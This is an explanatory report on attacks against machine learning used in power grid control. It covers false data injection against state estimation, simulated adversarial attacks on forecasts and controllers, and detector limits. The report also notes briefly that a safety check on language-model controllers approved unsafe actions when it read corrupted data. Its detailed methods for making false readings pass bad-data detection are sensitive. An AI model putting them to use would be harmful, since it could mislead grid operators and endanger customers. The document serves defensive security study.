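# Security research on machine learning in power grid control as a target for attack

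## How grid control rooms use data and machine learning

A power grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second because it stores only a little of the electricity it carries. Control room operators are responsible for that balance, and they monitor the grid through data from substations, power plants, weather services and customers' meters. Software turns the data into schedules, prices and warnings. Control rooms have worked like this for decades, but more recently some of the software has included machine learning models, which learn from past data instead of following equations that an engineer wrote.

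Security researchers, including Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, argue that this change is dangerous because an outsider who alters the data reaching a trained model can make it produce a wrong estimate, forecast or control action. Sometimes the alterations are too small for the usual checks to catch. A grid that relies on more such models would then have a larger attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can put data or commands into a system or take data out.

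How much this matters depends on where the models sit and what happens to their output.

### One day of operation

ERCOT, the grid operator in Texas, handles about 90% of the state's electric load and some 1,250 generating units. It has described its own use of machine learning in unusual detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

Grid operators start preparing for each day the day before with load forecasting, the prediction of electricity demand. The main inputs are past demand from meter readings, the calendar, and a weather forecast from a public or commercial service. If the forecast temperature is a few degrees too low, the predicted demand for air conditioning will be too low. Forecasts of wind and solar output also depend on weather data, so one faulty weather file can distort the forecasts of both supply and demand.

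The next step is unit commitment, which means deciding, usually a day ahead, which generators will run. Plant owners supply the costs, the start-up times and the list of units out for repair. In Texas, the owners make many of these decisions themselves, and ERCOT can order more units to start. Large steam plants need hours to warm up, so mistakes at this stage are hard to undo. If the demand forecast was too high, some plants burn fuel unnecessarily. If it was too low, the operator uses batteries, fast gas turbines and other reserves. If those run out, it resorts to load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep supply and demand in balance.

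In real time, dispatch software tells each running plant how much to produce. ERCOT's security-constrained economic dispatch runs about every five minutes and computes the cheapest combination of outputs that overloads no power line. It uses the owners' price offers, each plant's present output, the limits of the lines and a forecast for the next few minutes. A wrong value can raise the wrong plant's output or push too much power down a line. ERCOT found that erroneous input data caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and that some issues could go undetected for more than six months. This finding concerns prices, not blackouts, and ERCOT doesn't mention an attacker. But the finding shows that false inputs can get through dispatch software that has no learned model.

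SCADA, the system that collects measurements from substations and sends commands back to them, brings in voltages, power flows and circuit breaker positions every few seconds. Some substations also have phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings many times a second. If SCADA reports a breaker as closed when it is open, the control room software will treat a dead line as a live one.

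Rooftop solar is harder to monitor because most small inverters, which convert the current from the panels into the kind the grid uses, have no SCADA link to the control room. The operator relies instead on statistical estimates or on data from the inverter makers' online platforms, which sit on servers the operator does not run. A wrong figure would lead the operator to misjudge how much demand the panels are covering, and so how much other plants must supply when the sun goes down. The inverters themselves are also a security concern, and Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) mentions a project there to find weaknesses in them and in similar equipment.

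None of these measurements is perfect, and some are always missing. State estimation is the calculation that turns them into one consistent picture of voltages and flows. Suppose meters show 60 megawatts entering a substation on one line and 40 on another, while the only line out shows 130. The substation cannot send out more power than it receives, so at least one meter is wrong. The software looks for the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings, given the map of the network and the laws of electricity. It then computes each measurement's residual, which is the difference between the measurement and the value implied by the estimated state. Bad-data detection rejects measurements whose residuals are too large. With enough other meters nearby, it can usually pick out the faulty one. But because it relies on disagreement, false readings that agree with one another are much harder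 to catch, and this weakness has been proved mathematically.

In the last step, the operator decides whether to act, using the estimated state and software that calculates what would happen if a given line or plant failed. The operator may order a plant to raise or lower its output, switch a line, or shed load. If the estimate is wrong, the operator may relieve a line that isn't overloaded or fail to relieve one that is.

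Much of grid control also runs without human involvement. Automatic controls adjust the output of some plants every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency steady, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Most of this equipment follows fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning, so a highly automated grid can contain very few learned models.

### Where the learned models are

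Machine learning has advanced furthest in forecasting. As of August 2025, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was running two machine learning forecasting tools, one for how much charge the state's batteries hold and one for the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast is an average of seven models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake by any one model, but it would help less if all seven took in the same false data. ERCOT's staff read the forecasts on an internal web page, so the forecasts do not directly control any equipment.

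Other companies are making similar changes. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes a headline about Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility that is shifting toward AI-driven forecasting through a partnership with Google. Another headline is about a New York audit of utilities' use of AI, which cited "growing dependency" as a risk.

Other tools are on trial or in development. ERCOT has been building one to find the faulty inputs behind strange prices, a job it had done with hand-written rules, and early results suggested that the new tool diagnoses causes faster. This example runs counter to the researchers' worry, because the learned model would help protect dispatch from bad data. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the eastern United States, has also experimented with artificial intelligence. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes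 the technology's potential as enormous but adds that it "will not be fully realized overnight".

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, began funding tools in 2026 to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reported that July in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. The work is at an early stage. PNNL (2026), one of the laboratories involved, has an award for AI in power system planning and operation, and describes the purpose of this first phase as identifying promising pathways.

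Several of the newest projects are about planning, which happens months or years before any electricity flows. Brookhaven Lab is leading a three-year, $14 million project to build a model that could simulate, in 24 hours, a billion scenarios for connecting new loads. In December, *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) covered ERCOT's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is also about studying new connections. A corrupted planning model could lead to a bad investment, but it would not immediately trip a line.

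Most uses of machine learning closer to direct grid control are still being researched or planned. ERCOT listed faster real-time optimisation of power flows only as a potential use, along with large language models, the kind behind chatbots, which could read SCADA data and recommend load shedding in an emergency. Researchers have built neural networks for state estimation. They have also used reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward, in a grid simulator for emergency control and for keeping voltages in range. According to Zhang and colleagues, the French transmission operator RTE hopes eventually to run its network autonomously with the help of machine learning.

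The latest proposals go further and use AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed such proposals for power systems and three other fields. They found that the benchmarks developers use to test agents don't match what real operation requires, and that there is a lack of safety guarantees for when someone tries to mislead the agent.

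ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done, and it describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. ERCOT must also comply with critical infrastructure rules from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. It thinks some definitions in those rules may need revision before it can properly use cloud computing for protected systems. Much machine learning elsewhere runs in the cloud, so the rules probably delay adoption. They may also prevent outsiders from accessing some models.

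### Advice and automatic action

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It separates passive systems, whose recommendations people can review before acting, from active systems, which directly influence control. The agencies warn that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice. They advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, and say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

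Some learned models already act on their own at a small scale. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for local jobs such as spotting anomalies, balancing loads and holding equipment in a safe state. Their guidance covers critical infrastructure in general, so it doesn't show how common this is in power grids.

The distinction between advice and action is also not always clear, because a demand forecast that feeds directly into commitment or dispatch software can change what plants do without anyone reading it. Human review offers little protection if the operator's screen shows the same false data that misled the model. One remedy in the guidance is to train staff to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses.

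### The vocabulary of attacks on models

The US standards agency NIST (2025) publishes a widely used taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its main terms are easiest to understand through the example of a spam filter.

Evasion means misleading a trained model through its inputs. For example, a spammer might reword a message and add a few harmless phrases until the filter lets it through. The reworded message is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to make a trained model give a wrong output. Poisoning means corrupting the data on which a model is trained. A spammer might do this by opening thousands of email accounts and marking junk in all of them as "not spam", so that the next version of the filter learns to let junk through.

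A spammer with a complete copy of the filter could calculate which words to change. This is a white-box attack, which assumes full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker does not know the model's parameters and might instead send test messages to their own account to see which ones arrive.

In a grid, evasion might mean altering the temperatures used to forecast tomorrow's demand, and poisoning might mean tampering with the past demand data used to train the forecasting model. Both are forms of false data injection, which means altering measurements or other inputs so that the operator's software produces a wrong result without raising an alarm. Unlike a spammer, who only has to send an email, a grid attacker first needs access to a data stream, and researchers who simulate attacks often assume the attacker already has it.

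Machine learning could make such access easier to get. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that adding AI may create new attack surfaces, particularly where it introduces connections reachable from the internet. ERCOT says that a new application may use data that nobody had considered sensitive, and that the security of those data may need another look once critical decisions depend on them. This second problem does not seem specific to machine learning, since a conventional forecasting program with the same new inputs would raise it too.

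### AI as target and AI as tool

This report covers attacks on AI used in grid control, in which someone feeds false data to a model that the grid operator relies on. People also use the phrase "AI threat to the grid" for attacks in which someone uses AI as a tool, such as using a language model to find flaws in a utility's software or to write convincing emails to its staff.

Official documents distinguish attacks on AI from attacks that use it. A 2024 risk assessment by the US Department of Energy (DOE) lists "adversarial attacks against AI" and "hostile applications of AI" as separate categories, alongside unintentional failures and compromise of the AI software supply chain. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* makes much the same division. Programme names can still be confusing. The "Secure From AI" part of DOE's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient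 Technologies and Systems*, for example, is about defending energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI. For attacks on AI, DOE has a separate platform, the Mjölnir testbed, where it says companies can upload their own models and test how well they withstand attack.

It matters whether an attack targets machine learning or uses it, because evidence about one kind of attack is weak evidence about the other. An attacker can use a language model to compromise a utility that has no machine learning, and can mislead a forecasting model using only a spreadsheet.

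AI has a third role, as a defence, which overlaps with the others. Saman Zonouz, who leads a Georgia Tech laboratory that uses AI to detect attacks on power systems, calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid". He warns that some of the tools meant to secure a system can give attackers a new way in.

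## What the mathematics of false data injection shows

Bad-data detection looks for meter readings that are inconsistent with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011) that an attacker who knows the network can choose false readings that add no inconsistency. They had presented a first version in 2009, and most later research on false data injection in power grids builds on the proof.

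### The linear model and the residual test

The proof uses a simplified description of the grid that engineers call the DC model, although it describes alternating current. In this model, the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. The voltage angle of a bus, or connection point, is how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. The angles determine all the flows, so they are the state the software has to estimate.

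The model is a single equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown angles, and e is the list of the meters' random errors. H is a matrix with one row for each meter and one column for each angle. It depends on the layout of the network and the electrical properties of the lines. Since there are more meters than angles, no set of angles fits every noisy reading exactly. The estimator chooses the angles that make the sum of the squared misfits as small as possible, and gives accurate meters more weight. If W is the matrix of weights, the estimate is

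x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The estimated angles imply a value for every meter, Hx̂, and the residuals are the differences z − Hx̂. The software takes the square root of the sum of the squared residuals, ‖z − Hx̂‖, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold τ. Operators set τ from the known accuracy of the meters, so that untampered readings cause false alarms at a chosen rate, such as 5%.

Now suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, and chooses a = Hc, where c is any list of errors in the angles. The new estimate is

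(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate is now wrong by exactly c, but the residuals have not changed. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. This is because the test only checks whether the readings are consistent with each other, and the false readings are what the meters would have shown if the angles really had been different by c.

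### A three-bus example

In a simple example, three buses form a triangle, with identical lines between them and a meter on each line. The true flows are 100 MW from bus 1 to bus 2, 200 MW from bus 1 to bus 3, and 100 MW from bus 2 to bus 3. The difference in voltage angle between buses 1 and 3 has to be the same by either route, so the first and third flows must add up to the second.

| Line | True flow (MW) | One meter altered: reading | Estimate | Residual | Two meters altered: reading | Estimate | Residual |
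|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 150 | 133.3 | 16.7 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 200 | 200 | 216.7 | −16.7 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If the attacker changes only the first meter, to 150, the first and third readings add up to 250 instead of 200. Least squares spreads this 50 MW mismatch evenly, leaving a residual of about 17 MW on each meter. With meters accurate to a megawatt or two, that would raise an alarm. But because the three residuals are the same size, the software could not identify which meter was wrong.

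If the attacker also lowers the third meter to 50, the sum is 200 again and the residuals fall to zero. The operator now sees 150 MW arriving at bus 2 and 50 MW leaving it. Bus 2 therefore appears to serve a customer load of 100 MW, although it actually passes on all the power it receives.

Extra information makes the attack harder. If the operator knows that bus 2 has no customers, the software can treat zero load there as a certain measurement, and these false readings fail. If each bus also had a meter for the power entering or leaving the grid there, the attacker would have to alter at least five of the six meters.

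The triangle is one case of a general rule that Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*. In the linear model, with a flow meter on every line, the residual test checks that the angle differences around each loop of the network add up to zero, and nothing else. The triangle has one loop and so one check, while the IEEE 118-bus test system has 186 lines and 69 independent loops. A line that belongs to no loop gets no check, so a false reading from its flow meter would leave no residual.

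### How many meters an attacker needs

Liu, Ning and Reiter tested their result in simulation on five IEEE test systems with between 9 and 300 buses. In each system, an attacker free to choose which meters to compromise needed only four to cause some undetected error. The number doesn't grow with the size of the grid because most buses connect to only a few others, so shifting the angle at a remote bus affects few readings.

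Causing a chosen error is harder. The attacker had to alter at most 27 of the 1,122 meters in the 300-bus system to shift any one angle by a chosen amount, and roughly 60 to 140 meters to shift ten angles at once.

These figures assume that the attacker can reach the most useful meters. When the researchers picked the compromised meters at random, the attacker needed 30 to 70% of all meters for a reasonable chance of success. With 30%, the chance of finding any undetectable error was about 0.6 in the 300-bus system and 0.1 in the 118-bus system. An attacker who can't satisfy a = Hc exactly can still hide an error within the tolerance for ordinary meter noise, but the tolerance limits its size.

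The researchers conceded that the attack has several practical limits. The attacker must know the network's current configuration, which changes often with maintenance and equipment failures and is normally available only in control centres. Many meters are in physically protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice that something is wrong. In 2009 the researchers had warned that errors could grow in later processing and lead to "catastrophic impacts". In the 2011 version they concluded more cautiously that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

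### When the attacker knows less

An attacker with an inaccurate model of the network will leave some disagreement among the meter readings. Suppose that in the triangle the attacker overestimates the reactance (resistance to alternating current) of the line from bus 2 to bus 3 by 20%. To hide the extra 50 MW on the first meter, the attacker would lower the third meter's reading by about 42 MW instead of 50. That leaves a mismatch of 8 MW, or residuals of about 3 MW per meter, which might pass as noise. But quadrupling the attack would quadruple the residuals, making them harder to mistake for noise.

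Pan, Teixeira and colleagues (2017), in *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, studied an attacker who knew the layout of the IEEE 14-bus system but had line parameters that were wrong by up to 10, 20 or 30%. The chance of detection rose with the size of these errors. The study also compared two attackers. The first could alter all 11 required meters but had parameters up to 20% wrong, while the second knew the network perfectly but could alter only ten. The second could do more damage at the same risk of detection. This is a good reason to protect the network model in the operator's database as well as the meters.

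Keeping the network's details secret gives only limited protection, however, because past readings reveal a lot about them. Li and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need the full layout, only the loops and the relative properties of the lines in them. Using recorded flows on every line of the 118-bus system, they recovered more than 99% of this information, on their measure of overlap, as long as noise in the records stayed below about 6%. At 10% noise, they recovered about 91%. The attacker would still need a large set of the operator's records and a way to alter live readings.

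### The AC equations

Real estimators generally use the AC equations, which include voltage levels and reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. These equations are nonlinear, so false data that exactly fit the linear model fit the AC equations only approximately. Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, note that an AC estimator will detect an attack designed for the linear model if the attack is too large. To design an attack for the AC equations, the attacker must also estimate the present voltages and angles, but only in the part of the grid under attack.

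Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested this protection in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, using real control room software on a simulated network of 14 substations. Their target was the reading from a line that normally carries 260 MW. When they falsified that reading alone, the software accepted errors of up to 20 MW and rejected the meter once the error exceeded 30 MW. They then used the linear model to calculate matching changes to seven readings from five substations, and the software accepted an error of 150 MW without a bad-data alarm. At 200 MW, the estimator failed to find a solution.

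The nonlinear equations limited the attack, but the limit was more than half the line's normal flow. The false data also caused the software that analyzes possible equipment failures to give 27 warnings instead of two. An operator might respond by changing a system that was working properly. Teixeira and colleagues assumed an attacker with detailed knowledge of the network and access to several substations, and they remark that someone with such resources could probably do worse.

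The AC equations don't remove the underlying problem either. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the residual as the distance between the readings and the nearest physically possible set of readings. False data close enough to a physically possible set will pass, however the attacker produced them. Xiao and Weng argue that the same limit applies to learned detectors that rely on a similar distance. Li and colleagues could recover the AC constraints when they knew the network's layout, but they leave open whether an outsider could do so from measurements alone.

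### From a wrong estimate to an overloaded line

A false estimate harms the grid only if a person or software acts on it. Liang and colleagues simulated attacks on a 24-bus system in which the operator's response to the false data overloaded a line. Some of the same researchers later published two studies of grids that follow the N-1 rule, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single component.

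*Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that false data could cause overloads on a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid after a component had failed. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) stressed that the attacker would have to control a large share of the measurements and also physically cause the failure. It called such an attack conceivable, but only for an extremely sophisticated attacker. The number of meters needed to fool the estimator is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to cause a blackout.

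### Protected meters and independent measurements

The most direct defence is to secure some of the meters. In the triangle, securing any two of the three is enough, because two true flows determine the third. In general, the secured meters must determine every angle on their own, so that any nonzero error is detectable. For the 300-bus system, this means securing about 300 carefully chosen meters out of 1,122. Securing fewer would still block some attacks and make others harder.

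Adding meters helps less than securing them. When Teixeira and colleagues assumed that the operator measured everything it could, attackers had to alter more readings, but they could still attack every measurement that had been vulnerable before.

Phasor measurement units provide a more independent check because they measure voltage angles directly. The North American grid has more than 2,500 of them, according to El Mrabet and Ranganathan (2026) in *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*. A trustworthy unit at bus 2 of the triangle would expose the false angle there. But the units take their timing from GPS, and the same review describes an experiment in which fake GPS signals distorted their readings. A timing error of a few microseconds was enough to exceed the relevant standard's error limit.

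### Learned detectors and missing noise

Defenders can also use machine learning to train a detector on normal readings, so that it can flag unusual combinations even when the residuals are small. In simulations for *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), a detector with the loop constraints added separated false readings from normal ones better than one that learned from data alone.

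Attackers can use machine learning too. A generative model trained on past readings can produce a complete set of plausible measurements, so the attacker doesn't need a model of the network. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, October 2026) showed that such data tend to have less noise than real measurements.

The reason is that training minimizes the squared difference between the generators' output and real readings. Random meter errors are unpredictable, so the best guess for them is their average, which is zero. The generated readings therefore reproduce the regular pattern but lose much of the noise. In the triangle, real meters might show 100.7, 199.2 and 99.6 MW, which don't quite add up. Readings that add up almost perfectly every time would be suspicious, but the standard test flags only residuals that are too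 large.

The team proposes flagging residuals that are too small as well as those that are too large. They simulated the 14-bus and 118-bus systems with the AC equations, using demand records from ERCOT and random meter errors of about 1%. They set the upper and lower limits using only 1,200 normal snapshots, then tested the method on false snapshots from three kinds of generator. The standard test caught between 1 and 5% of the false snapshots, no better than its false alarm rate. The two-sided test caught 89 to 93% in the 14-bus system and 99% in the 118-bus system, with false alarms on about 4% of normal snapshots.

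In the same experiments, a neural network trained on the 2009 type of attack recognised that type almost perfectly but caught practically none of the machine-generated data.

When the meter errors were correlated or not normally distributed, the two-sided test caught the one attack tried under those conditions only 70 to 88% of the time. The team did not test it against attackers who put realistic noise back in. The test also would not help against the original attack, because adding Hc to genuine readings keeps their natural noise and leaves the residuals unchanged.

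### The baseline for machine learning

The estimator in the 2009 proof uses weighted least squares and no machine learning, so an operator that removed every learned model from its control room would still have this weakness. The weakness is therefore the baseline for measuring any risk that machine learning adds, whether or not real intruders have ever exploited it. To show that a learned forecast or controller makes the grid more vulnerable, researchers need to do more than show that false data can fool it. They need evidence that fooling it takes less access or knowledge than fooling the estimator, does more harm, or can be done through data the estimator never used.

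## What simulated attacks on forecasting, estimation and control found

Researchers study how false data affects a trained model by building a copy of the model and attacking it in simulation. They can measure how far a forecast or control action moves, and sometimes how a simulated grid responds. But most have not tested a simpler method against the same attack, so they have no baseline.

### Early tests on forecasts

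In one of the earliest experiments, Chen, Tan and Deka tested two neural networks (*Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, 2018). The first classified voltage signals as normal or as one of three kinds of disturbance. Its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 67.5% when the researchers made small changes to 40% of the points in each signal. The second forecast the electricity use of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle. Its average error rose from 5.3% to 26% when they changed the temperature data by about 0.4% and the occupancy data by 2.4%. With changes of about 2% and 12%, the error reached 55%.

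Without access to either network, the simulated attacker trained a substitute on similar data, found changes that misled the substitute, and fed the same changes to the target. Yize Chen, the first author, later co-wrote four studies of attacks on forecasts and controllers, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

The next study was about a whole country's demand. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, trained three kinds of neural network on Swiss demand from 2015 to 2017, the calendar, and weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. They let the attacker alter only the temperatures, because these come from an outside service. The attacker's aim is an optimisation problem with a limit:

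minimise γ f(x̃), subject to |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every temperature i

Here f is the forecasting model, x is the list of original temperatures, x̃ is the altered list, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows in any temperature. This limit keeps the changes small enough to escape attention. The attacker looks for the lowest possible forecast if γ is 1 and the highest if γ is −1. The problem is the reverse of training, in which the operator adjusts the model's parameters to minimize its errors.

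Changing temperatures by at most 4°F raised the average forecast error from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. Even a 1°F change moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, when demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The attacker did somewhat better by sending test inputs to the forecasting model than by training a substitute, even under the generous assumption that the substitute had exactly the same training data as the target.

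False temperatures will distort any forecast that uses them. If an attacker can change each temperature by at most ε, the most they can shift a linear model, which multiplies each temperature by a fixed weight, is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, if all the weights have the same sign and a 1°F rise in every temperature adds 1% to the forecast, an attacker limited to 4°F can shift it by 4%. A neural network doing much worse than a linear model under the same attack would be evidence against the network. Chen and colleagues tested only neural networks, so their experiment can't separate the risk of machine learning from the risk of trusting one weather service.

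### From a wrong forecast to load shedding

Chen and colleagues also simulated what a grid operator would do with the false forecasts. Software used each forecast to decide which of seven generators would run the next day, with a reserve of 3%. Only those generators could then serve the real demand, and if they couldn't produce enough, the simulation cut off some customers.

In a ten-week test, an attacker who used temperature changes of up to 4°F to lower the demand forecasts caused load shedding on 19 to 22 of the 70 days (27 to 31%). The reserve was too small to cover the shortfall. A 3% reserve on an 8,000 MW forecast is 240 MW, but real demand could exceed the false forecast by more than 1,000 MW. In one example, the software left a 1,500 MW generator off, and the others could not meet the midday peak.

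Raising the forecasts did less harm because it only added costs. On some days, the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

This simulation was much simpler than a real grid. It did not limit how much power the lines could carry, and it did not allow corrections to the day-ahead schedule. A real operator could respond during the day, for example by buying power from neighbouring countries.

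The follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), included line limits by using the IEEE 14-bus test system. As in the earlier study, the reserve was 3% and the operator had no chance to correct the schedule. With unaltered forecasts, the simulated grid never shed load. An attacker who knew the network and could change the temperature data by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Altering the forecast for a single load was enough on more than 40 days. These shortages occurred even though the grid's generators could produce over 1.5 times the yearly peak demand, because plants that were switched off couldn't help.

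### Restoration and flexible factories

Forecast errors matter more when the grid has little power to spare, as after a blackout. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulated a local network of 123 buses that had split into four microgrids, small areas that each run on local sources such as batteries and solar panels. Planning software reconnected customers in stages, using neural networks to forecast their demand. The attacker changed a few of the weather values used in the forecasts for seven buses.

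Three of the four microgrids failed at some stage. In the worst case, altering four values left about 81% of the microgrid's demand unmet. The other two failures left 22% and 1% unmet.

Small forecast errors caused these failures. In a run with eight altered values, the worst microgrid failed at its second stage when the forecast was 2,822 kW and the true demand was 2,844 kW, a difference of 0.8%. The sources responsible for balancing the microgrid could not change their output quickly enough to make up the difference. Ordinary forecasts are often wrong by more than this. The Swiss forecasts had about twice that error with unaltered data, and small areas are usually harder to predict than whole countries. A restoration plan with so little margin could easily fail without an attack, a possibility that Chao and colleagues excluded by assuming that the forecasts were otherwise accurate. Their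 result is a good argument for holding more power in reserve during restoration, as they recommend, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning.

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) simulated factories that save money by using more electricity in the hours when a neural network predicts low prices. The attacker knew everything about the network and altered its inputs, which were forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. The factories still kept about 90% of their savings as long as the changes were too small for a person to notice. Kortmann and Cramer judged from charts of the altered data that this limit was roughly a tenth of each input's standard deviation.

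The attack that distorted the price forecast most did the least financial damage, because it tended to move the whole day's prices up or down together. Suppose the true prices in three hours are €40, €60 and €100, and the false forecast is €90, €110 and €150. Every price is €50 too high, but the first hour is still the cheapest, so the factory makes the same decision. A second attack was designed to reverse the order of the day's prices, making expensive hours look cheap. It caused smaller forecast errors but larger losses. When the changes were five times the size that a person might miss, it wiped out the savings of the most flexible factories and left a simulated aluminium plant worse off than if it had ignored prices.

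The size of a forecast error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it causes. A factory that shifts its demand to the wrong hour pays a little more for electricity, while a grid operator with too few plants running may have to cut power to some customers. Kortmann and Cramer measured only the factories' costs, not the effect on the grid if many factories moved their demand to the wrong hours. Neither they nor Chao and colleagues tested a simpler forecasting method.

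### Learned state estimators

The usual least-squares estimator needs at least as many measurements as unknowns. Local distribution networks often have too few live meters, and their operators may not have an accurate model of the lines. Researchers have therefore proposed estimators that learn from past data.

Afrin (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Data-Driven State Estimation Techniques*, attacked two data-driven state estimators on a modified IEEE 33-bus system. Afrin published part of these experiments with Omid Ardakanian. One estimator combined several neural networks. The other used a much simpler kind of learning, looking for the most similar measurements in past records. The attacker could read and change every measurement and send test inputs to the estimator, but did not know how it worked.

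Bad-data detection allows larger deviations in readings that normally vary a lot, so one version of the attack altered only those readings. Afrin adjusted the size of the changes so that the detector caught no more than about 10% of the false data. Both estimators still became less accurate, so the weakness isn't limited to neural networks.

Afrin then connected the estimators to a simulated controller that raises or lowers the voltage by adjusting a transformer. Over one simulated day, the attacks caused between 1 and 96 unnecessary adjustments and between 0 and 88 violations of the voltage limits. The attacks that caused the most adjustments caused no violations. An attacker who didn't know the estimator could disturb the controller but had little control over the effect. An attacker with full knowledge could raise the estimated voltages, so that the controller lowered the real voltage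 and kept it too low.

Afrin did not test a least-squares estimator under the same attack, but the 2009 attack can already change such an estimator's output without changing the residuals. By that standard, the learned estimators were no easier to attack undetected, because the detector still caught some of the false data. The attacker needed past data and a way to test the estimator instead of a model of the network. This advantage may be small, since past readings also reveal much about the network.

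### Learned controllers

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison between learned and unlearned controllers. It compares two controllers, trained by reinforcement learning to keep voltages and line flows within limits, with a conventional controller that calculates its actions from a simplified model of the grid. The attacker could see the measurements, test how a controller responded to different inputs, and change the measurements by about 5%.

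The table gives the average scores in 200 tests. The scores are mostly penalties for lost energy, overloaded lines and bad voltages, so a score closer to zero is better. PPO and A2C are the two training methods.

| Grid | Controller | No attack | Random noise | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus | Conventional | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6-bus | Learned (PPO) | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
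| 6-bus | Learned (A2C) | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39-bus | Conventional | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39-bus | Learned (PPO) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39-bus | Learned (A2C) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

On the 39-bus grid, the attack increased the conventional controller's penalty by about 70% and the learned controllers' penalties more than fivefold. On the smaller grid, it barely affected the conventional controller. In another test on the smaller grid, the attacker made a learned controller charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded a line for more than 8 of 24 hours.

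This is the best evidence that a learned model can be easier to mislead than the method it would replace. But it comes from one task on two small grids, and the scores vary widely from test to test. One learned controller did better with random noise than without it. The comparison may also favour the conventional controller, because the attacker searched for harmful changes by making small adjustments and watching the response. That may work better on a neural network than on a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

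The same researchers attacked a learned controller in the simulator for *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a competition in which controllers switch lines and rearrange substations to keep a grid running. False measurements cut its average reward by more than 75%, while random noise cut it by about 17%. However, the controller was weak even without an attack, keeping the grid running for only about 18 time steps on average, and the researchers did not test a conventional controller on this task.

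*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested much stronger controllers, including several winners of the competition. The attacker disconnected power lines instead of falsifying data, and learned which lines to choose by trial and reward. The winners lost over 90% of their performance. Random disconnections were also very damaging. On a 118-bus grid, they reduced the time one winner could avoid a blackout from 738 steps to 55. The main problem seems to be that these controllers coped badly with losing lines, whether from an attack or a storm. Both sets of results date from 2021 and may not apply to newer controllers.

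In a November 2026 simulation of controllers that use language models, researchers found that a safety check can approve unsafe actions if it reads the same corrupted data as the agent.

### Training against attacks

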